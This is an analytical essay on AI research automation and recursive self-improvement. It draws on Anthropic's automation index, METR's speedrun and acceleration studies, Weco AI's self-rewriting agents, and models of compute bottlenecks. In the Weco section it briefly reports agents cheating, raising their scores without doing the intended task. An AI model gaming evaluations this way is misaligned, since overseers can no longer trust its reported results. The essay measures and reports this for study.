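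Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its whole research process Claude carries out. Its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large portions of a task under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

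To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its lowest level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so the rater comes from the same model family as the system it rates. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. It rises when a task passes from a person to Claude, even if the task takes as long as before, and it stays at 26 percent if Claude makes a task ten times faster while working under close direction.

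### An agent that rewrites a research agent

The loop in premise 1 also requires that a better research agent be better at making research agents. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, which makes research agents, come close to testing this directly in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). In their system, an inner agent tries to improve a program's score on tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling-style puzzle, with a fixed budget in dollars. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The system tries each new version on the whole set of tasks and keeps it only if its solutions do better on data that the inner agent never sees. Because the budget is fixed, any gain has to come from a better method rather than extra compute.

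In an eight-day run without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them beat the best version so far. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own production agent, the result of two years of human work. Two further runs produced two and four improvements. The final version also matched or beat Weco's production agent on four outside benchmarks not used for selection, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. On a separate set of tasks, the rate at which agents cheated by raising their score without doing the intended job fell from 55 percent to 32 percent.

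The gains are real, but they came from the software around the model, such as how the agent searches for solutions and what it keeps in memory. The inner agent's model stayed the same, and so did the outer agent, which matters more for premise 1. Each accepted rewrite became the code that the next round edited, but the improved agents did not do the editing, so the run could not show improvements speeding up further improvement. Srikanth and colleagues separately tested this by putting one of the improved agents in the outer role. It kept producing useful rewrites, but the results were too noisy, and more runs too expensive, to tell whether it did the job better than the production agent.

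### How fast the models improve

Estimates of AI's productivity gains have risen steeply, but they vary with who is asked. Technical workers surveyed by METR in May 2026 reported that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold figure from Anthropic's research teams two months earlier. By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model put the figure at about twelvefold on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. These answers came from informal Slack polls and interviews.

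The calibration would have required a twelvefold uplift over its 16 points. Anthropic's staff reached that uplift over a larger gain in capability, because the models had improved further by October, so the response per point may not have risen much. If the models were gaining about 30 points a year on Anthropic's version of the index and the uplift doubled in three months, the response was about 9 percent per point, the same as before. If the uplift doubled in less than two months, the response was above 15 percent per point.

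Measuring the models themselves avoids relying on what staff believe. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published estimates of how much its models' progress on the index had accelerated. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that the estimate depended on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, the next major release, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The larger figure covers only about two months, so a single unusually good model could account for it.

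METR has since looked at a longer period. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it used Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. In a report of 5 November, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The October 2025 break fits the earlier calculation that gave 1.86. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

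Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, an Argentine newspaper report, adds that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use in research and development. At that share, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR allowed for an overall speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But the figure could understate future progress if Anthropic automates more of its research.

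Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removed details are commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

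A feedback loop can double the pace of progress while still below the threshold. Suppose that staff, chips and other outside inputs keep growing at a steady rate. Each unit of progress brings P further units through the loop, those bring P² more, and so on. If P is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − P), so feedback eventually multiplies the pace by that factor. A P of 0.5 doubles it. The calibration's 0.56 would multiply it by 2.3, and METR's figure of 1.7 for AI alone corresponds to a P of about 0.4. This comparison is rough, since Claude already gave some help before October 2025 and the pace may not have settled yet. The formula also assumes that P is below 1, so it can't be used to prove that P is below 1. But it does mean that Anthropic could have doubled its pace and still need more chips and staff every year to keep it up.

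Premise 2 also depends on who has the agents that provide the speedup. Most of the acceleration that METR found came from researchers using AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. The models that provided this acceleration were internal ones that Anthropic had not released, and three of them finished training between July and October. Rivals could not buy these models, so the agents stayed with the developer that made them, as premise 2 requires. But OpenAI also has its own agents, and METR's report covers only Anthropic, so nobody can yet say whether a developer with better agents gets a larger speedup than one with worse agents.

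## Whether AI research gets harder faster than agents improve

The calibration sets the return to research at 1, but the true value depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. If that difficulty grows faster than agents improve, the feedback weakens, and a leader needs its better agents just to maintain its pace.

Economists usually describe this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

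dA/dt = L^θ·A^(1−β)

A is again algorithmic efficiency, and L is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent on L is usually written λ, but the equation for the gap already uses λ for the extra growth from being ahead, so this equation uses θ (theta) instead. If θ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. θ is usually lower than 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

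β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder. The percentage growth rate of A is L^θ·A^(−β), so if L stays the same, a one percent rise in A lowers the growth rate by β percent. With β at 0, a fixed staff could keep up the same percentage growth forever. With β at 0.6, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about a third. To keep growth steady, a developer with θ at 1 would then need about 52 percent more research input each time A doubled. The exponent 1−β is the strength of the feedback loop that involves no AI. It was 0.4 in the earlier example, which is a β of 0.6.

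The best-known evidence that β is above 0 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with results across the American economy. For example, the density of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper for its finding that steady progress takes ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

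Research can still progress quickly as it gets harder. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density. Whether feedback can outpace the growing difficulty depends on this ratio.

### What a doubling of research effort buys

The ratio, called r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research input. In the Jones model, r is θ/β, the return to research in the calibration. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to examine what would happen if AI did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips.

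Their toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the papers required rise only from two to three to four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, all the doublings would fit into eight months. Progress neither speeds up nor slows down if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, which is an r of 1.

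The Jones model gives the same threshold. If efficiency gains let a fixed stock of chips run proportionally more AI researchers, L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L gives dA/dt = A^(1+θ−β), so E is 1+θ−β. E is above 1 only if θ is larger than β, and therefore only if r is above 1.

Progress could be fast for a while even if r were below 1. If the first doubling after full automation took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35 percent longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r were 3 instead, the second doubling would take 19 days, the third 12 and the fourth under eight.

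### Estimates of r for software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares ways of estimating r from past data. The simplest divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input, as the calibration did. More elaborate methods add random variation, including sudden jumps, to the Jones model and then fit it to the data. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, made one such jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks.

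Forethought lists Epoch AI's central estimates of r: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The image recognition estimate is the most relevant to modern AI, but its 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. These early estimates are based on research that people did before agents took over much of the work.

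The data are also weak. To estimate r for a chess program, a researcher has to decide whether to count as input only the people who work on leading chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. If efficiency and the first group both grew by 40 percent a year while the second group grew by 10 percent, r would be 1 by the narrow count and 4 by the broad one. Efficiency is also hard to measure, because a new method may save a lot of computing on one problem and little on another. Erdil and colleagues add that often no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than assuming that input has no effect. Estimates of r from such data therefore depend largely on the assumptions behind them.

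Eth and Davidson adjust the figures both up and down. Better fine-tuning and better software around a model multiply the gains from more efficient training, which might increase r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency measures partly miss, might double it again. Their best guess is then about 1 to 4. But developers made this progress while their computing power was growing, which may explain some of it, so Eth and Davidson lower the guess to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. They also accept that r must eventually fall to 0 as software approaches physical limits, but they see no reason to think those limits lie just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research.

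An r above 1 is enough for self-sustaining acceleration only once AI does all the research. Until then, a one percent rise in efficiency adds less than one percent to research effort, so r has to be higher. At the calibration's 9 percent per index point, each percent of efficiency adds about 0.56 percent to effort, and r would have to exceed about 1.8. At the more cautious 3 percent per point, it would have to exceed about 5. A threshold of 1.8 is near the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, and 5 is far above it.

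### Agents and the low-hanging fruit

The Jones model sums up the state of research in one number, A, so it cannot show whether the improvements still to be found are easy or hard. That matters if agents can find only the easy ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples with a robot that works cheaply but cannot reach the top of the tree. The share of apples left is:

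h·e^(−px−qy) + (1−h)·e^(−px)

Here h is the share that agents can reach, x is spending on people, and y is spending on agents. People find apples at rate p anywhere on the tree, and agents find them at rate q only on the lower part.

Suppose agents can reach half the apples and find those five times as fast as people do for the same money, with p at 1 per $1,000. With a budget of about $660, either people or agents would leave 52 percent of the apples on the tree. With twice that budget, people would leave 27 percent and agents 50 percent. So even if one agent does as well as one person, two agents may do worse than two people.

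Cunningham and Shetty infer that each new generation of agents brings a one-time jump in progress. The agents quickly make the improvements they can, and then people continue at their earlier rate until better agents arrive. The jumps may be hard to tell apart in practice, because companies release models often and use AI to help people work faster. From a loose reading of the evidence, they thought agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by a week to a month of professional work.

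One example is a project by Andrej Karpathy, who let an agent work for two days on code that trains a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together reduced training time by about 11 percent. Karpathy had missed these changes himself, but many were adjustments to settings.

Progress can still sustain itself as research gets harder if each generation of agents makes the next one capable enough. Suppose one extra point of capability puts another 0.8 percent of the possible improvements within reach, and each percent found adds 1.5 points to the capability of the next generation. Each gain in capability is then 1.2 times as large as the last, and progress accelerates. If there are fewer improvements at higher levels of difficulty, so that a point of capability brings only 0.5 percent within reach, each gain is 0.75 times as large as the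 last and progress slows. Recursive self-improvement therefore depends on how many improvements are only slightly too hard for today's agents.

### What agents achieved in the NanoGPT speedrun

In July, METR (2026) measured how far agents could get on a problem that people had already worked on intensively. The problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive records.

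METR first estimated how much it costs for people to make progress. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records, which together improved the time by 9.8 percent. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then adjusted its estimates using the contributors' own. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work per one percent of speedup, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. The true cost may be higher, because these estimates leave out much of the background reading and thinking.

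METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve on record 78, which took about 86 seconds. It calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same speedup (about $660 in the apple-picking example). The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, roughly what one or two human contributions would bring.

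The maintainer of the speedrun judged about 70 percent of these two models' ideas good enough to include and called one of them, an improvement to data loading, the "coolest one". But he described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. METR estimated that people had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the speedrun.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated human cost. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if a one percent speedup cost people $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. METR's setup also wasted money on experiments, which made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR doubts, however, that a cheaper setup would have raised the final speedup much. Record 78 already included some improvements by AI, so agents may have had fewer easy gains left to find.

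The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also did not test people working with AI, which produced most of the acceleration at Anthropic. The study is therefore better evidence that agents working alone run out of ideas than that AI contributes little to research. Older models produced no gain and newer ones produced a small but real gain, which also fits the apple-picking model, in which later agents can reach higher apples.

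The study's results for humans give less support to the idea that research keeps getting harder. As the time fell from three minutes to one and a half, the labour needed for each one percent speedup stayed about the same, which implies a β near 0. Contributors said good ideas were getting scarcer but their own tools and intuition had improved. METR doubts that the labour needed would stay this stable over a wider range, and one doubling of speed on a small model is weak evidence about frontier research.

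### Growth spurts

Agents may also improve one part of AI development until another part limits further progress. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Suppose training requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI helps improve only the second. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. A further tenfold gain cuts the total only to 50.5, and overall efficiency can never more than double because the first process still uses 50 units.

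At the start, a one percent improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent. After the first tenfold gain in that process, the same improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.09 percent. So E could be above 1 early in the spurt and fall below 1 later, even if the agents never got worse at improving the process. A spurt also ends if the process reaches a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

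Cunningham and colleagues expect larger boosts in work where checking whether a change helps takes few resources, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, than in designing new model architectures. Most of the agents' successes so far fit that expectation. A developer's fastest gains may therefore be weak evidence of how long its overall acceleration will last.

A lead gained from a spurt shrinks again once the follower goes through the same spurt, as on Ord's path towards a ceiling. In this example, the capability ratio would at most double in the meantime, and the leader would keep the gain only if it had also found a way to improve the first process.

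### The leader reaches the harder problems first

The Jones model also shows roughly how much harder problems slow a leader down. If the leader's A is twice the follower's, β is 0.6 and θ is 1, then with equal research effort the leader's percentage growth rate would be only about two-thirds of the follower's. To keep the ratio at 2, the leader would need about 52 percent more research effort than the follower.

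Better agents might supply that extra effort, and premise 2 holds if they supply more than is needed. In the calibration, effort rises 0.56 percent for each percent gain in efficiency. A leader with twice the follower's efficiency would therefore have about 47 percent more effort, which is slightly too little to keep its lead from shrinking. If effort responded slightly more to efficiency, or if β were slightly lower, the lead would grow. If the return to research and θ were both 1, β would also be 1, and the leader would need twice the follower's effort, far more than it would have.

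A follower also needs less effort to make progress if it can use existing ideas. METR found that an original change in the speedrun took about eight times as much effort per percent of speedup as a copied one. METR (2026) had already traced where the ideas behind the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times as fast, came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and inventions a factor of only 1.6. The contributors began by following published research, and a larger share of their later records were inventions. A leader in AI research has to invent more often because it has fewer existing ideas to use.

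The main reply is that more capable agents may open new lines of research, which would give the leader more easy improvements to find. People have done this in the speedrun. One contributor invented Muon, a new method of adjusting a model during training, which cut the time by 21 percent in October 2024. Another borrowed a way of connecting layers from image-processing networks, and later records built on it. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries can create room for agents to make further improvements, although their model leaves this out. METR also found that deep ideas kept appearing throughout the speedrun, including two in its later stages.

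There is little evidence yet that agents can open such lines themselves. All four speedrun records credited partly to AI systems were shallow or moderate in METR's classification, but so were many recent human records, and four are too few to show a difference. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, reports a more direct test, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors, who graded the results, rejected both attempts. The agents responded unimaginatively to flaws in their research designs and had trouble abandoning approaches that weren't working.

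Evidence from two papers isn't enough to establish what later models will do. If a leader's agents learned to open new lines of research, β could fall for that developer while its follower was still working through the old ones, and the lead could start to compound. The advantage would last only while the new line stayed private. The Muon optimizer, for example, was public, and the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 soon used it in training.

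## Whether computing power for experiments sets the pace

The agents in the test on unpublished papers needed a computing budget because researchers can rarely predict without an experiment whether a new way of training a model will help. They have to train one model with the new method and one without it, then compare the two. Computing power spent on these tests is called experiment compute, as distinct from the computing power used to train or run the final product. If a developer's agents produced a hundred times as many ideas, the developer would still have the same chips to test them on, so most would have to wait.

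Limited computing power for experiments could stop an acceleration even if r were well above 1. In Forethought's toy model, for example, four AI researchers might achieve only slightly more than one researcher would if every paper needed experiments and the stock of chips were fixed.

### How much extra researchers add

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity formula. For research it is:

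R = (a·L^ρ + (1−a)·X^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here R is research effort, L is labour (from people or agents) and X is experiment compute, which some papers write as E. The weight a sets how much labour counts at the start. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and below 0 a shortage of either holds back research effort even if the other is plentiful. Economists also express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is above 1 when ρ is positive and below 1 when ρ is negative.

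Suppose a is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so R also starts at 1. The table shows R if the developer adds researchers but no chips.

| ρ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

R has a ceiling when ρ is negative because L^ρ then shrinks towards 0 as L grows, leaving only the term for chips. R approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), which is 2 at ρ = −1 and 32 at ρ = −0.2. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson gives a ceiling of about 30 for ρ = −0.2, assuming an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. The ceiling is lower if labour has less weight. If a were one third, close to the share of training costs that went to researchers' pay in the estimate mentioned earlier, the ceiling would be 1.5 at ρ = −1 and 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

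Extra researchers add less and less to R long before it reaches its ceiling. At the start, one percent more of them adds 0.5 percent to R, whatever ρ is. After a hundredfold increase, one percent more adds 0.28 percent at ρ = −0.2 and only 0.01 percent at ρ = −1. Because this effect on R is one link in the feedback loop through AI, E falls as the number of agents grows, even if the agents keep getting better. But at ρ = −0.2 the fall is slow enough that research could still become many times faster. Davidson quotes Epoch AI's view that the length of a software-driven acceleration depends on how much experiments and insight depend on each other, and that there is no good estimate of this.

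### What companies' spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to supply one. They first worked out what σ would mean for a developer that had automated its research but had a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, explosive growth requires r to be above 1, as in the Jones model. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the work speeds up, so with a at 0.5, r would have to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires research to get easier as it advances (β below 0). A fixed human staff could then produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

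Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from how companies had spent their money. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. The more easily a company can replace staff time with computing, the more it should increase its computing per person in response. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

Their first analysis treated research compute as the input, as in the formula above. It gave a σ of 2.58 (a ρ of about 0.6), which means that labour can replace chips quite easily. The second instead used the number of experiments near the size of the latest models that a company could run, calculated by dividing its research compute by its training compute. As models grew, the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for them, which suggests that they couldn't do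 without them. This analysis gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two analyses disagree about whether a useful experiment has to grow with the largest models. The answer also determines whether better software can relieve the shortage of chips. If a useful experiment stays the same size, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments and twice as many agents. Both inputs then grow, and there is no ceiling. If experiments have to keep up with the frontier, better methods increase the size of the latest models and of the experiments by the same factor, so a developer can't run any more experiments than before.

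Whitfill and Wu don't know which analysis is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute should not have changed its result. It is also less robust than its headline figure suggests, because σ fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. That is below 1, but if a is 0.5, the ceiling would be more than 300-fold, and other limits would probably matter first. So in practice, how far σ is below 1 matters more than whether it is below 1.

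The largest gap in the data is research compute, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, so the second result could be badly wrong.

Later estimates suggest a very different ratio. Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion, based on figures journalists had seen in investor documents. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that only 9.6 percent of this went to the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. That implies OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other research computing for every dollar on final runs. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimates of σ if the true ratio had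 stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, where final runs took 22.6 percent (MiniMax) and 12.3 percent (Z.ai) of spending on research computing. The rest paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and for models that were never released. This spending shows that companies currently find extra research computing worth buying, but not how much a hundred times more labour would achieve with the same chips, which depends on ρ.

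Even forecasters who predict rapid automation expect experiments to use a lot of computing power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will devote 35 percent of its computing power to research experiments and only 5 to 10 percent to running its AI researchers. In the simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, computing power for experiments stays constant while AI labour grows in proportion to software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models when AI labour can replace human labour, leaves out computing power for experiments but notes that it could be a bottleneck.

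*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that the data and assumptions on both sides are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest one in which a company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. The company could reduce the cost by using AI labour instead of human labour. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

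But doubling the staff would reveal little about ρ. With a at 0.5, it would raise research effort by 33 percent at ρ = −1, by 40 percent at ρ = −0.2 and by 47 percent at ρ = 0.6. Research progress is so hard to measure that a company would struggle to tell these gains apart. With ten times the labour, the gains at the same values of ρ would be about 80, 180 and 360 percent. AI agents make such a test more practical, since a company can run ten times as many agents for a month far more easily than it can hire and dismiss ten times as many people.

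### Improvements that need large models

Chips may also limit what a developer gains from methods it already has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without certain improvements and measured how much computing each one saved while reaching the same accuracy. Most cut the computing needed by less than half. After adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could still explain less than a 100-fold gain.

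Most of the remaining gain came from improvements that save more as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the trend continues up to the amounts of computing developers used in 2023, the transformer would reduce the computing needed 352-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data saves a further 3.7-fold at that scale. The total, including smaller improvements, is 3,360-fold, and the transformer and the better balance account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

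On this account, some of the apparent progress from new ideas came from a few old ideas that became more valuable as developers bought more chips. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year. If a developer's efficiency grew at that rate while its research effort tripled every year, the return to research would be about 0.4 instead of the 1 used in the calibration, and P would be correspondingly lower.

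These estimates are uncertain. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are very long extrapolations, and a small error in the LSTM trend would change them a lot. The estimates also exclude progress since 2023 and improvements made after the main training run, including teaching models to reason.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use two equations to show what this could mean for automated research. In the usual model, capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute T:

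C = A·T

Better methods then raise capability without limit, even if T never changes. For an extreme case in which methods need scale, they suggest:

C = min(A, T)·T

In this case, raising A above T does not increase capability. Suppose T is 100 and a developer's agents raise A from 100 to 1,000. The first equation gives a tenfold rise in capability, from 10,000 to 100,000, but the second gives no rise. If the developer then doubles T to 200, its capability under the second equation quadruples to 40,000, because it can use some of the methods it had already found. A leader with an A of 1,000 and a follower with an A of 100 would be equally capable if both had a T of 100.

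Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that AI research has to work like this. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to build large models. If chips had been scarce, they would have had little reason to look for methods that help only at a huge scale, and no way to test them. A developer that told its agents to make the best use of a fixed stock of chips might find methods that suit smaller training runs, as university laboratories already try to do.

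### Getting more from each experiment

A developer short of chips can also try to learn more from the chips it has, most obviously by running smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu calculate that if researchers can predict how a method will perform at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run 1,000 tests with the computing power needed for one full-scale run. This helps from the start, but it eases the chip limit over time only if the predictions keep improving. If agents learned to predict from ever smaller tests, the number of useful experiments could grow with no extra chips.

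But predictions from small models can be wrong. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing extra computing power between a larger model and more training data. The rule gave too little to data, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models in the original study. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods may even make small models worse and large ones better, so developers without enough chips might never discover them. But in their own comparison of the transformer and the LSTM, the growing gap was visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, although a test at a single size would not have shown the gap growing.

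Agents could also choose their experiments better. If Karpathy's agent had ruled out half of its unhelpful changes in advance, it would have needed about 360 experiments instead of 700 for the same result. However, Anthropic says people still have an advantage over its models in choosing what to try. If chips are scarce, then, a developer would lose less by running fewer agents than by running agents with worse judgement.

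### Competition for chips

If a shortage of chips does limit research, better agents give a developer less of a lead. Suppose two developers have the same number of chips (X = 1), but the leader's agents do 1,000 units of work and the follower's do 100. With a = 0.5, the leader's research effort would be nine times the follower's at ρ = 0.6, 74 percent higher at ρ = −0.2, and less than one percent higher at ρ = −1. If the follower also had twice the leader's chips, the leader would be only 7 percent ahead at ρ = −0.2, and at ρ = −1 the follower would have about twice the leader's research effort. A developer with good-enough agents could therefore keep up when chips are scarce, provided it had enough chips.

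The main developers' computing power differs by less than a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each had for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Estimate (millions of H100s) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
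| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. The figures also don't include the share of computing that went to research, which can differ between companies. At OpenAI, that share was roughly half in 2025.

A lead in AI can produce a lead in chips. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys chips for the experiments and training that produce still better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in an extended version of their model and point out that it already operates inside single companies. It could also support premise 2. In the equation for the gap between two developers, chips that the leader can afford only because it is ahead add to λ, not to its fixed advantage Δ, so they help the lead compound.

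The loop through revenue could be stronger than the loop through research agents. In the extended model, a developer's feedback is self-sustaining if P and the strengths of the revenue loops add up to more than 1. Suppose each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brought a developer 5 percent more revenue, and the developer expanded its computing in proportion. One percent more training compute adds 0.065 points to the index, so it would raise revenue by about 0.33 percent. One percent more research compute would raise revenue by about 0.22 percent, if compute makes up two thirds of research effort and the return to research is 1. With staff as the other third, P was about 0.2, so the total is about 0.75. The total would exceed 1 if each point raised revenue by more than about 7.5 percent. The revenue gain per point is an assumption, and a developer's revenue also depends on how good its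 rivals' models are.

Anthropic's accounts show that the loop exists but is slow. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Its spending on computing rose less than fourfold, to $8.95 billion, and at least 66 percent of that went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it ordered most of the computing it used in early 2026 before most of the new revenue arrived. A follower six months behind would reach the leader's present level before chips ordered by the leader today were running. The leader can rent extra computing at short notice, but usually at a higher price.

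Until recently, investors paid for much of this growth. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic's computing costs were far higher than its revenue over the past three years. Investors can also fund a follower, so this source of chips depends on their expectations rather than on being ahead. Anthropic now has to meet those expectations. Tom's Hardware estimates its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending, and growth reportedly slowed in the third quarter. A leader that makes such commitments on the strength of its lead can get into trouble if the lead brings in less money than it expected.

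A shortage of chips doesn't seem to have made Anthropic content with good-enough agents either. The company told investors that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had. Yet in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) infers that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. A share prospectus is weak evidence about how research works, but Anthropic evidently doesn't expect chips alone to determine which developer wins.

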